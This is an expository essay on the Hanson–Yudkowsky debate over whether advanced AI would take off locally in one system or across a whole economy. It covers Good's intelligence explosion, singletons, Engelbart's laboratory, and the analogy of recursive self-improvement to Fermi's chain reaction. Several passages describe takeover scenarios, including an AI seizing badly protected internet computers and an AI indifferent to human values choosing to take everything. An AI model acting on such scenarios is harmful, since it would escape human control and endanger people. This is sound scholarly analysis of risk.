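# The debate over whether advanced AI arrives as one system or as a broad economy

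## What the two sides disagreed about

People who expect machines to match and then exceed human intelligence disagree about how widely that intelligence will be spread. Some expect a local takeoff, a fast rise in which one project or system far outgrows everyone else. Others expect an economy-wide takeoff, in which machine intelligence grows much as industry did, across many firms and systems that trade with and copy one another. The whole economy might then grow much faster without any participant getting far ahead. The disagreement matters for safety as well as economics, because if one system can outgrow the rest of the world, the outcome depends on the goals it was built to pursue.

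The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the question its standard form in a long series of posts on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they then shared, in November and December 2008. Hanson taught at George Mason University and had spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Carl Shulman and James Miller wrote guest posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated live in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. In 2013 Yudkowsky's institute published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), which contains the posts, comments by Hanson and Yudkowsky, a transcript of the live debate and some later papers.

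### Good's argument of 1965

The exchange has its roots in an idea from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human being in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

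The philosopher David Chalmers later filled in the steps in *The Singularity* (2010). He starts from a machine, built by people, that is more intelligent than any person. Because it is better than people at designing machines, it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed it, it can therefore design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, so if every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines.

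Getting from there to an explosion requires further assumptions. The intelligence of different systems must be comparable on some measure, and nothing must stop the machines from using their abilities. Chalmers mentions disasters, lack of motivation and deliberate prevention as possible obstacles. The gains must also not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes a later paper in which Chalmers named this assumption the proportionality thesis: within a certain class of systems, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. If each increase led to a much smaller one, the series would continue, but the gains would soon become very small.

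This reasoning does not require the explosion to happen inside one machine. Chalmers describes a sequence of machines, and each could have a different owner. Good wrote in his abstract that ultraintelligent machines, in the plural, would design all the later ones. The argument would hold if a thousand firms' AIs each contributed a little to everyone's next generation. It would also hold if a single program rewrote its own code, which is the case Yudkowsky had in mind. That case is the purest form of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly uses its abilities to improve those same abilities. Getting from Good's conclusion to a single winner takes a further argument, which Hanson disputed.

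### Singletons

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the most concentrated political outcome a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

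The definition covers a wide range of cases. A superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart would be a singleton, and so would a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Bostrom even counts a moral code that spreads to everyone because it tells its followers to favour one another, provided that it coordinates behaviour across world society. An ordinary world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. A singleton may contain an enormous variety of agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

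A dominant AI is therefore not yet a singleton. In the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky defined a "winner-take-all" technology as one that tends to leave some local entity with the *option* of becoming a singleton, and he said explicitly that the entity might not take it. It might already have bound itself by an enforceable treaty, or it might not want to rule. (A lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world is now called a decisive strategic advantage.) Yudkowsky did expect an AI indifferent to human values to take the option. He compared its choice to one between gaining 10 by sharing and trading and gaining 1,000 by taking everything.

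A singleton can also arise without a dominant AI. Bostrom notes that political organization has grown from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international institutions, and that both the League of Nations and the United Nations came out of world wars. Another catastrophe might push governments further in the same direction. Yudkowsky hoped that if no mind could improve itself quickly enough to take over, human minds running as software would set up a common constitutional order under majority control. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, a forecast that is compatible with Hanson's view of AI.

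### How fast, how local, how general

Arguments about takeoff often merge three questions: how fast machine capability rises, how local the rise is, and how general each system is. Answering one does not settle the other two.

In a post of 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that a fast, local jump in capability was likely at some point in the development of AI, with "fast" meaning "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He called this event "FOOM". It would produce an AI far smarter than anything else around, able to deliver in a short time technical advances that would take people decades. Ten days later he loosened the timescale, writing that his core argument did not require a one-week takeoff and would still hold if FOOM took two years. He was measuring time in sequential computing steps. Processors running at two gigahertz perform about 10<sup>15</sup> sequential operations in a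 week, 10<sup>17</sup> in two years and 10<sup>19</sup> in a century, and Yudkowsky regarded that whole range as a narrow window.

Hanson replied that the longer schedule made a difference, because if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was hardly unheard of. But a two-year takeoff stays local only if rivals fail to notice it, or notice it and cannot copy it or catch up, whereas a weekend takeoff stays local almost by default because nobody has time to react.

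Yudkowsky observed that most people who rejected his scenario objected to its speed, whereas Hanson objected to the claim that the change would be local. Hanson accepted that change could be rapid. He inferred from the statistics of earlier jumps in growth, including farming and industry, that the next jump would bring a doubling time of a week to a month. His separate model of an economy in which emulated human brains do the work gave a doubling time on the order of months. In his closing remarks in 2011, he again granted that growth could happen very quickly on a world scale, and asked how local it would be.

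The motion for the live debate was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon control a larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had controlled of theirs. Hanson, who opposed it, said that about half the spread of farming came from the original farmers taking over territory and half from neighbours who copied and interbred with them. Edinburgh gained something from being early to industry but did not take over the world. Hanson's side therefore accepted that AI could produce large winners, but denied that they would control a larger share of their world than earlier winners had. The audience vote moved from 45 for the motion and 40 against to 32 for and 33 against, with many more undecided. Hanson played down the victory, remarking that contrarians usually win such debates.

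Speed and locality affect each other. When an audience member pressed them, both men agreed that a local outcome becomes more likely if one process speeds up while everything else keeps its pace. Relative speed is what matters. Hanson pointed out that a year is a long time in a world economy that doubles every month. Yudkowsky later offered a deliberately absurd limiting case. If some simple trick gave its finder superintelligence within five seconds, no competitor would find it in that time, and there would be a single winner almost regardless of how the rest of the field was organised.

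The same 2013 report describes two extremes. In the local one, there are few projects, they keep their research secret, and their designs are too different for them to exchange many improvements. A seven-day lead then becomes a very large one when the leader's abilities rise sharply. In the global one, there are many AIs of similar design, and each earns more by selling an innovation than by keeping it to itself, so laggards catch up cheaply. Yudkowsky leaned towards the local extreme, but he warned that the features of each extreme need not occur together. An economy-wide takeoff is also not automatically safe for people. Yudkowsky added that it might still leave biological humans out, since an improvement that one AI can sell to another does not transfer to a human brain.

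The question of generality came up in 2011, when Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about what kind of thing intelligence is. Yudkowsky said that many teams in the history of technology had got far ahead. Hanson replied that they had got ahead on something narrow, while the imagined AI had to get ahead on everything. He compared intelligence to what makes New York a good city, which is found only in thousands of small things. Yudkowsky compared it to a car, a single machine with a design and a function. Eric Drexler's later model, comprehensive AI services, attributes general intelligence to a whole body of specialised services rather than to any one system within it. Here too, generality is separate from locality, because one company might own every specialised service, which would concentrate power without any general agent, or a hundred rival companies might each own a fully general AI.

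Counting AI systems has also become harder since 2008, because many products and agents can now run on one large trained network, called a base model. An AI agent uses tools and acts on its own to pursue a task over many steps, and thousands of agents working for different customers may share one base model. Anyone may download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so competing firms or hostile states can hold identical copies. A thousand such copies may count as one AI or as a thousand, depending on whether the question is about design, ownership or control.

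### The size of the gap

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on a good deal, and Hanson listed their common ground in "Setting the Stage", a post of 18 November 2008. Both thought machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and carry almost unprecedented risk. They thought it would more likely than not appear within a century, even though progress up to then did not strongly suggest the next few decades. It might come from direct programming or from brain emulation, which means running a working software copy of a particular human brain. They also agreed that some people should already be thinking about how to make such machines "friendly". They differed modestly on which route was likelier. Hanson expected emulation first, in two to six decades, while Yudkowsky expected hand-written AI.

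Hanson thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance at less than 1% and believed Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. In his printed reply, Yudkowsky credited Good with the underlying idea and did not address the number. Two weeks later, however, he called a fast, local jump "likely", which suggests a figure well above 10%.

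The two men may have disagreed partly because they had different events in mind. In December, Hanson restated the claim as an AI growing from unimportance to world domination within roughly a week, which he estimated as a gain of over twenty orders of magnitude in capability. Yudkowsky did not accept that description. He imagined some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude that would take it as far as advanced nanotechnology, and further gains after that. His scenario is less extreme than the one Hanson called improbable, although it still ends with one system far ahead of everyone else.

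Hanson also did not want the scenario ignored, even though he put its probability below 1%. He told the 2011 audience that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right, that somebody ought to be working on it, and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate. He complained that such a dramatic story drew attention away from other disruptive futures, including his own scenario of brain emulations. A danger of this size deserves a few specialists if its probability is 1%, but it is hard to justify making anything else the centre of the field if the probability is 10% or more.

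Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement over the numbers rested on a disagreement about evidence. Hanson relied on concepts that students of economic growth had already applied to many different cases, and he thought Yudkowsky had to show why anyone should prefer concepts he had worked out himself. Yudkowsky replied that a trend is a reliable guide only while the causes behind it hold. Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer chips' power, had held for decades while human engineers did the designing. He argued that the pace should rise if minds running a million times faster took over the work, though he would not say by how much. Each man pointed out a weakness in the other's method. Hanson's depends on which past events one counts as similar, and Yudkowsky wanted to include the origin of life and the origin of human minds. Yudkowsky's gives only loose, qualitative conclusions, which are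 hard to check against a growth curve.

Yudkowsky also asked how surprised Hanson would be if the historical series of growth stages did not continue. Hanson gave this a probability between a quarter and a half. He was therefore fairly open to a future that broke with the past, and doubted only that the break would happen inside one machine.

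## Engelbart's laboratory: why a small team did not outgrow the world

Hanson opened the 2008 exchange with "Fund UberTool?", the first post in his and Yudkowsky's collection, which asks readers to judge an imaginary company's business plan as a venture capitalist would. UberTool Corp has found a set of tools that help to improve one another, and it plans to spend millions on a burst of mutual improvement. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements to itself and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It stays secretive until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

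The plan relies on what Hanson called aiding cycles. One type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Computers aid chip design, for example, and better chips make better computers. A cycle may also run through many tools. Progress is fastest when the cycle is short and each tool helps the next a great deal. Hanson observed that bursts of progress from such cycles usually end quickly, and that at most three in human history had been large and sustained enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate. UberTool's investors would have to believe that its burst would last and that the rest of the world would not catch up in the meantime.

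Yudkowsky commented that he would want to see an invention on the scale of animal or human brains, because he considered farming too low a standard. He also said he would distrust an UberTool company that talked about return on investment, because people who really believed in such a plan would not act that way.

### The laboratory at Menlo Park

Of the people Hanson knew of, Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute in Menlo Park, California, had come closest to enacting the plan. In a 1962 report, Engelbart proposed using computers to increase people's ability to understand and solve complex problems. He ranked this work alongside fusion power, space exploration and the conquest of cancer in social significance in *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*.

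*Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002) describes the method Engelbart called bootstrapping. His staff put an aiding cycle into practice by building a tool, testing it in their own daily work and then refining it, so that each version would speed up the development of the next. The method also produced quick results to show the military agencies that gave the laboratory growing funds after 1963. On 9 December 1968, Engelbart and his group demonstrated their On-Line System to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The audience saw a mouse, linked documents and video conferencing in a single system for writing, editing, scheduling and running programs. By 1969 the team had grown to about 30 people.

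Engelbart then needed more users. His student David Evans had complained in a dissertation that the system helped individuals but did not support people working together. Engelbart hoped to find a community of users on the ARPANET, the Pentagon-funded forerunner of the internet, and in 1967 he volunteered his laboratory as the network's information centre. His staff did not welcome the decision. He meant to draw the network's users into the On-Line System, but many wanted only a reference library, and simpler e-mail programs kept his from spreading.

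Several project veterans, including Bill English and Jeff Rulifson, left in 1970 and 1971 for Xerox's new Palo Alto Research Center. In 1972 Engelbart put the remaining staff through a social experiment with compulsory weekly meetings, where they complained about unclear goals, his leadership and the drift from research into service work. ARPA, the Pentagon agency behind the network, stopped funding the project in 1974, and the institute sold it to the company Tymshare in 1977. Xerox, Apple and Microsoft later brought many of the project's ideas to the public.

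### Thousands of small insights

Hanson (2008), in *Friendly Teams*, concluded from Engelbart's experience that a few key insights are seldom enough. Engelbart understood what computer tools would look like long before others did, yet the tools did not seem to make his team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software demonstrated would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. A team of 30 cannot supply these alone, however good its central idea. Hanson then asked why anyone should believe that a small team of AI minds could improve itself until it took over the world, if the same plan looked unreasonable for UberTool.

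The history supports part of this diagnosis. Richard Watson, one of the laboratory's managers, wrote in 1973 that the information centre had often seen the network's needs in terms of the On-Line System and had sometimes failed to meet the real ones. Bardini and Friedewald conclude that developers must learn what users need afresh at each stage, from the first experiments to wide adoption. Engelbart's staff had been their own first users, and what they learned from that did not carry over to users outside the laboratory. But Bardini and Friedewald also describe causes of the laboratory's decline that have little to do with how many insights a tool requires, such as a sponsor that gave vague instructions and an organisation built around one man's crusade. Better management might have kept the laboratory open longer.

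*Timing Technology*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, mentions Engelbart among technologists whose visions were accurate but early. That reading fits well with Hanson's, because a technologist who is early needs things that other people have not yet made, such as cheap computers and fast networks, and a small laboratory could do little to speed up their development.

### What widens the gap between competitors

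In his next post, "Friendliness Factors", Hanson put the question in general terms. If several firms are competing to make the next generation of a lawnmower or a mobile phone, how much better will the best product be than the second best, or than the average? The larger the gaps, the more each firm should worry that this round of competition will be its last. Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect the size of these gaps.

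The gap between firms depends partly on how "lumpy" the design is. If quality depends on a few crucial choices, one firm may get them right while the others get them wrong, but if it depends on thousands of small choices, luck tends to even out and the firms finish close together. Cumulative advantage also widens the gap, because the winner of one round has more resources for the next. So does a prize that costs much less to seize and defend than it is worth, such as a rich mining claim. Network effects can do the same when users want whatever product others use, regardless of its quality.

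Other factors narrow the gap between competitors. When information leaks, rivals copy the leader. Engelbart's laboratory leaked a great deal, since it showed its best work to a hall full of fellow professionals and then lost senior staff to Xerox. Shared standards make leaked information easier to use. In April 1971, nine of the 25 computers on the ARPANET were the same model, the PDP-10, and Engelbart's staff wrote a version of their system for it so that other sites could use it. Interdependence also narrows the gap. A phone maker that buys its screens from a supplier passes on some of its success, and the supplier can offer better screens to everyone else. Firms may also all survive if each adapts to a different niche, and antitrust law may stop a few from becoming too dominant.

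Hanson used the list to explain the past. The form of life now on Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of any other, which is the largest possible gap. He attributed the much smaller gaps in farming and industry mainly to information leaking more easily, helped by shared standards. He thought this boded well for the future.

In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Hanson doubts that innovation in any particular future technology will be very lumpy. But he concedes that "meta-innovation", meaning change that raises the rate of innovation, has arrived in at least four huge lumps, beginning with natural selection. He thinks one final key step probably set off each of them. UberTool claims to have made this kind of discovery, and anyone who expects an AI to improve itself rapidly is expecting one too. The record of ordinary products is therefore a poor guide to whether such a step is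 possible, although even a large lump can spread quickly to everyone if information leaks.

Yudkowsky agreed with all the factors Hanson had listed and suggested more. One was structure variance. The more differently competitors are built, the more their results will differ and the less they can borrow from one another. Another was "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output feeds its own further work or changes its own structure. He thought that these two factors and cumulative advantage explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He also proposed shared values, since competitors who want similar things have less to lose by sharing information, and exclusivity, since an AI that seized the internet's poorly defended computers could keep other AIs off them. He mentioned four more factors that other people tended to focus on: outside limits on power, a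 lack of ambition, binding agreements to share the proceeds, and the tendency of successful competitors to divide and multiply.

Hanson added many of these suggestions to his list, but he was not sure he understood recursivity. He did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than a human team making tools, and much of the later argument depended on this point.

### Dreams of self-sufficiency

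Nine years earlier, Hanson (1999) had argued in *Dreams of Autarky* that people who expect dramatic technological change tend to imagine units that need very little from anyone else. ("Autarky" means economic self-sufficiency.) A living cell makes most of what it needs, and until a few centuries ago a small tribe did too. Modern wealth, however, comes from people in one place making goods with parts and materials from many others. Human minds evolved before this interdependence existed, and Hanson suspected that futurists unconsciously imagine future units as self-sufficient, like those tribes.

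One of Hanson's examples was a space colony, which would at first have to produce nearly all of its own physical goods because transport to orbit is so expensive. A self-sufficient colony in Antarctica or under the sea would be easier to build, yet hardly anyone wants to build one. Another example was the "genie" factory, a refrigerator-sized machine that would build any consumer product atom by atom from a design and a few chemicals. Hanson pointed out that manufacturing took about 15% of GDP, while the physical capital used in manufacturing took only about 5%. Direct control over atoms could lower only the cost of that capital. Lowering the other costs would require automating the whole process inside one device, including quality control, waste management and recovery from errors, which would take far more advanced AI than anyone had.

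Hanson thought the idea of one group outgrowing the world was the same mistake on a larger scale. Such growth requires an area of technology where progress depends only on earlier progress in that area, so that a few researchers can keep it going at will, and where success is enough to let them take over everything else. Hanson wrote that the world had not yet seen such a technology. Chip design is more typical. Each reduction in size is harder than the last, but the industry keeps up because a richer world can spend more on the problem. A firm that cut itself off from the world would lose that growing support.

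Hanson's argument is about incentives. He asked whether people would choose self-sufficiency when it was so inefficient, without claiming that it was physically impossible. The argument works well against a space colony, which gives up a great deal and gets little in return. It is weaker against a project whose members expect to gain control of the world, because they might accept years of inefficiency to get it. For AI, Hanson forecast that software would become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single module that could pass for human in conversation. The general-purpose chatbots of the 2020s went against that forecast, though the firms that make them are far from self-sufficient.

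Hanson applied similar reasoning to the inside of a mind when he compared intelligence to New York. "Is the City-ularity Near?", a post he wrote in 2010, before the live debate, starts from the value of land in and around New York, which one estimate put at $5.5 trillion in 2002. On Hanson's figures, that was more than a quarter of the value of all land in developed countries. The land is valuable because of how people have organised the city, but nobody deeply understands why that organisation works so well. Hanson imagined geniuses who discover a complete theory of cities and use it to design a perfect city. They earn trillions as everyone moves there, spend the money on still better designs and finally conquer the world. He wrote that nobody fears this because nobody believes in such a theory. He thought the parts of a mind depend on one another as intricately as citizens do, so minds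 too improve best gradually. A designer starting from scratch would avoid some of the difficulty of making changes, but would have to know beforehand which changes were good.

The comparison illustrates Hanson's view vividly, but it assumes the point in dispute, that no compact theory of intelligence exists. Cities also differ from software in a way that matters for his conclusion. A programmer can make ten thousand copies of a program, alter each one slightly and keep the best, which a planner cannot do with New York. The programmer could find useful changes this way without understanding beforehand why they work.

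### A loop that never reached the mind

Yudkowsky answered the Engelbart example on 26 November 2008, in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". He agreed that Engelbart would have failed even if he had followed the UberTool plan. He thought this was because the improved tools never improved the minds that designed them.

Yudkowsky used writing as an example. A word processor lets an author cut and paste, but most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which happens in parts of the brain that nobody can observe directly. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the work went into struggling with the typewriter, an expected improvement of 20% becomes 2%. Engelbart had written in 1962 that there was no need to wait until researchers understood how mental processes work. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had made the same mistake as the AI researchers of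 his day, who mistook the visible symbols for the core of thought.

Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computer tools had made office workers only 10% more productive than those of 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that what counts is whether each gain produces another of similar size, not how large the gain is. He expressed this condition with the mathematics of nuclear chain reactions. For example, a compiler, which translates source code into a program that a machine can run, may make itself 50% faster when someone runs it on its own code. It does so only once, because a faster compiler is no better at finding further improvements.

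Yudkowsky then worked through what a small firm could achieve. If its tools raise productivity by 50%, and this leads to a further 10% gain and then another 1%, the total gain is about 67%, which is too little to compete with an outside world that has a thousand times as many people. The firm also relies on that world for most of its progress. If it creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own research speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. It would do just as well to sell its tools. In his account, computer mice did spread throughout the world, but slowly and as part of ordinary economic growth.

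Much of this is Hanson's own argument with numbers added, but the two men disagreed about what would happen if UberTool were itself a mind. If it were, and could automate more and more of the intellectual work that the outside world performed, Yudkowsky wrote, "then it would be a different story". Hanson thought that innovation by its nature required many contributors, and that this would be true for AIs as well. Yudkowsky thought many contributors were needed because only human brains could do the work.

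Both explanations predict that Engelbart would fail, so his failure does not favor either one. It is still a good reason not to expect runaway growth from better tools for human workers. Hanson had picked the most promising candidate he knew, and a gifted team spent years deliberately bootstrapping with tools that the industry later adopted, yet there was no obvious acceleration even inside the laboratory. The case is much less informative about secrecy, because Engelbart never tried to keep his inventions to himself and, as Hanson acknowledged, never suggested that his team might take over the world. It also provides very little evidence about tools that can do the designing themselves, which Engelbart did not have.

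### Swallowing the supply chain

The next day, in "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky considered what would happen if a project no longer had to buy most of what it used. Engelbart bought his hardware from chip makers and his electricity from a power company. He could not make either improve faster, so his gains could build on one another only within the small part of the process he controlled. A project that brought more of the process inside could improve more of it. Yudkowsky's test case was molecular nanotechnology, the atom-by-atom manufacturing that Hanson had criticised. A factory of that kind could make its own spare parts from the materials around it and build solar cells to power itself.

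Yudkowsky did not think that the first group to build a self-replicating machine would automatically win. Self-replication comes in degrees, and a machine might make 50%, 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need one expensive chip from elsewhere. If many countries were advancing through these stages and sharing some of their results, none would suddenly gain a monopoly. A lead in factories would not bring a lead in weapons either, since somebody would still have to design and debug whatever the factories made. He was therefore willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive gradually, with no state or company gaining a sudden advantage.

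He thought the danger grew when the loop included research as well as manufacturing. He imagined a world that already had such factories and was racing to produce brain emulations. If the emulations ran at ten thousand times human speed, fifty minutes would give them about a year of working time. A state that made its emulations 50% faster fifty minutes before its rivals did would gain an extra half-year of research in which to find the next improvement. In 2008, by contrast, a battery 50% better than existing ones would not have affected the balance of power until years after a laboratory announced it, because factories had to be built first.

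Yudkowsky made a similar point using time travel. A modern computer sent back to 1950 would probably not let anyone, even the Soviet Union, take over the world, because computing relies on a supply chain of chip factories. A nanofactory with a library of designs might, because it contains its own supply chain. He concluded that races become less stable as competitors absorb more of what they depend on, even if they all start level. He accepted that heavy trading of improvements might keep them level, but thought such a world would need stronger stabilising forces than the present one.

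Hanson answered that automation and self-sufficiency are different. Production might become almost fully automatic while each group specialised in automating one part of it and shipped the results to the others. Yudkowsky pointed out that the typical computer did its own hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialised processors, even though moving information cost almost nothing. Hanson replied that both computing and manufacturing were probably well adapted to present conditions, and that nobody knew how future conditions would change them. Yudkowsky's example is much weaker now, because phones and laptops routinely send AI tasks to remote data centres full of specialised chips. The AI companies that run those tasks, the nearest modern counterparts of UberTool, still depend on outside chip makers.

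Two days later, in a comment on Hanson's post "Total Tech Wars", Yudkowsky distinguished technologies by how far sharing could prevent one competitor from dominating. In some, progress is smooth enough that nobody comes to dominate even if competitors keep their work secret. In others, the leader gets further ahead through compound growth if everyone keeps secrets, but not if they share. There may also be technologies with "upward cliffs", where a single further discovery gives its finder the option of taking over the world, however openly the competitors have traded until then. Yudkowsky thought sharing would probably be enough to prevent domination in nanotechnology, but he put AI in this last group. Hanson replied that anyone who considered a technology far more winner-take-all than any before it needed a very good additional argument, and that he had not yet seen one.

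## The human brain and the chain reaction: how one AI might outgrow the world

Yudkowsky's argument for treating AI as a special case begins with where good designs come from. He gave it in June 2008 and extended it that November and December, in posts that he and Hanson later included in their collection. Good designs come from what he called an optimization process, which hits a very small target in a very large space of possibilities. Shuffling a car's parts at random would almost never produce anything that moves, so a working car must come from such a process. Natural selection and human thought are both examples.

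In this account, how fast a process improves its designs depends on slope, resources and efficiency. Slope is the number and quality of the improvements available near the current design. Resources are the computing power, trials and data the process can use to look for them. Efficiency is how well it uses those resources, which for a mind depends on how it works and what it knows. A research group can therefore speed up by moving to an easier problem, buying more computers or becoming better at research. An AI that works on its own design uses its resources to raise its own efficiency.

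### A fixed brain and a changing one

Yudkowsky distinguished designs from the process that produces them. A cat is far more complicated than the cycle of mutation, recombination and reproduction that produced it, but its genes do almost nothing to change that cycle. The few innovations that did change it, such as cells, DNA and sex, mark the great divisions in the history of life.

Human beings are in a similar position. Each scientific discovery makes others possible, but the brains that make them have the same main parts as those of the first farmers. Writing and the scientific method help people use their brains better without changing the circuitry. Yudkowsky's example was Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. The first person to discover it did not automatically start thinking that way.

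An advanced AI that writes a chess program solves an outside problem and remains unchanged. But if it devises a better method of storing and retrieving memories, and uses such a method itself, it can install the new version and approach its next problem with a better memory. Yudkowsky reserved the term "recursive self-improvement" for this case. He objected when people applied it to farming or science, which gave the world more thinkers and better methods but did not redesign the human brain.

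Hanson replied on 23 June 2008 that, if this theory were right, growth should have risen most when a new kind of optimization process appeared, less when something like sex or writing improved an existing process, and least with ordinary inventions. He considered a list of five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of them improved evolution itself, and none was a new kind of process. More recently, the arrival of humans, farming and industry had raised growth rates by similar factors, whereas Yudkowsky's theory seemed to require the first jump to be by far the largest.

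Yudkowsky answered that population and output were the wrong things to measure. A new kind of wolf might hunt 20% better while using 10% more energy. It would replace the old kind, but the land might then support fewer wolves, so evolution would have found a better design without increasing the population. The example is sound, but it makes the theory harder to test. Hanson said there was little reason to believe a theory that its author could not connect to the historical record. Yudkowsky replied that rough predictions needed less evidence than precise ones.

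### Where sudden gains could come from

Yudkowsky expected an AI's progress to be uneven even before it could redesign itself. One reason was what he called cascades, in which one improvement leads to another of a different kind. Farming, for example, kept people in one place, which made regular trade possible. Trade led to records of debts, which led to writing. He suspected that a similar series of changes had separated human brains from those of other apes.

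Another reason was insight, a piece of knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. Natural selection rarely produces anything comparable because it only tries small variations on existing designs. Hanson agreed that insights differ greatly in scope, but he thought a few were broad and most were narrow. Their 2011 debate came to focus on whether there were still powerful insights to discover in AI design.

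A third possibility was a resource overhang, a large stock of resources that a system could suddenly begin using. In "Hard Takeoff", a post of 2 December 2008, Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements. It might then rent a much larger cluster or take over badly protected computers on the internet. Even if ten thousand times as much computing power made it improve only ten times faster, the fifty years would shrink to five. Every later improvement would also run on the larger cluster and have a greater effect.

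Speed was another kind of overhang. Processors in 2008 performed about two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times. Yudkowsky thought that programmers did not know how to use this speed for thinking, and that the first design to use it would bring a large jump.

These overhangs depend on timing, because an AI can expand suddenly only if it can reach much more hardware than it already uses. Yudkowsky acknowledged this the next day, when he described an AI that could not take off by adding hardware because it was already using a huge amount. The companies that build the largest models today buy as much computing power as they can, which leaves less room for such a jump.

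### Just above one and just below it

Yudkowsky illustrated the effect of feedback with the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of layered uranium and graphite in a court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape from the pile, and others split more atoms. Whether the reaction grows depends on k, the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that split another.

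Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December, with 57 layers in place, he held the reaction back with neutron-absorbing rods, then withdrew the last one in small steps. After each step, the radiation rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that the radiation would now keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

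At that point k was 1.0006. If a pile starts with 1,000 neutrons and each generation is 1.0006 times as large as the last, it has about 400,000 neutrons after 10,000 generations. If k is 0.9994 instead, it has two or three left. The physics is the same in both cases, and the two values of k differ by little more than a tenth of a per cent. Someone who had seen only how the pile behaved with up to 56 layers would have had no reason to expect anything new from the 57th.

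In an AI, k would be roughly the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. For the compiler that runs on its own code, k is well below 1. Even if the time saved by each gain let it find another gain a fifth as large, a first gain of 20% would grow only to 24%, then to 24.8%, and never exceed 25%. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, could even change the rules it used to change its own rules, but it also ran out of useful changes.

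Yudkowsky thought these programs had failed because they were much less capable than the people who wrote them. He expected early AIs to stall in the same way and need constant help from their programmers. He thought the decisive change would come when an AI understood AI research about as well as human researchers did.

He knew the comparison was inexact. Neutrons are all alike, but an AI cannot make the same improvement to the same code twice, so k may fall as the easy improvements run out.

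Growth can also be slow after k passes 1. In his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky explained that about 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's pile were released late, as the fragments of split atoms decayed. Without these late neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. Because the reaction depended on them, it took two minutes to double. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

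Training runs, experiments and the construction of chip factories all delay AI development. If k rose gradually, there would also be a period when it was barely above 1 and each round of improvement added very little, during which rivals could catch up. A sudden local takeoff therefore requires k to rise well past 1 quickly, and the resource overhangs were one of Yudkowsky's main reasons for thinking it could.

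### Stopping short or exploding

Yudkowsky also compared recursion to compound interest. Someone who owns $10,000 in bonds at 5% and spends the interest receives $15,000 in interest over thirty years, while someone who reinvests it earns about $33,000. The first investor's total interest grows linearly, y = mt. The second investor's money grows at a rate proportional to the amount already accumulated, dy/dt = my, so it grows exponentially.

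Yudkowsky then applied this to history. Natural selection, working at a roughly constant rate, had improved brains at a steady or slightly rising pace. Human brains, which stayed much the same, had then produced knowledge and technology at a roughly exponential pace. An AI that redesigned itself would use its knowledge to improve the intelligence that produced it. Yudkowsky argued that progress should then either stop almost at once or become far too fast for people to follow. Steady growth on a human timescale would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought very unlikely.

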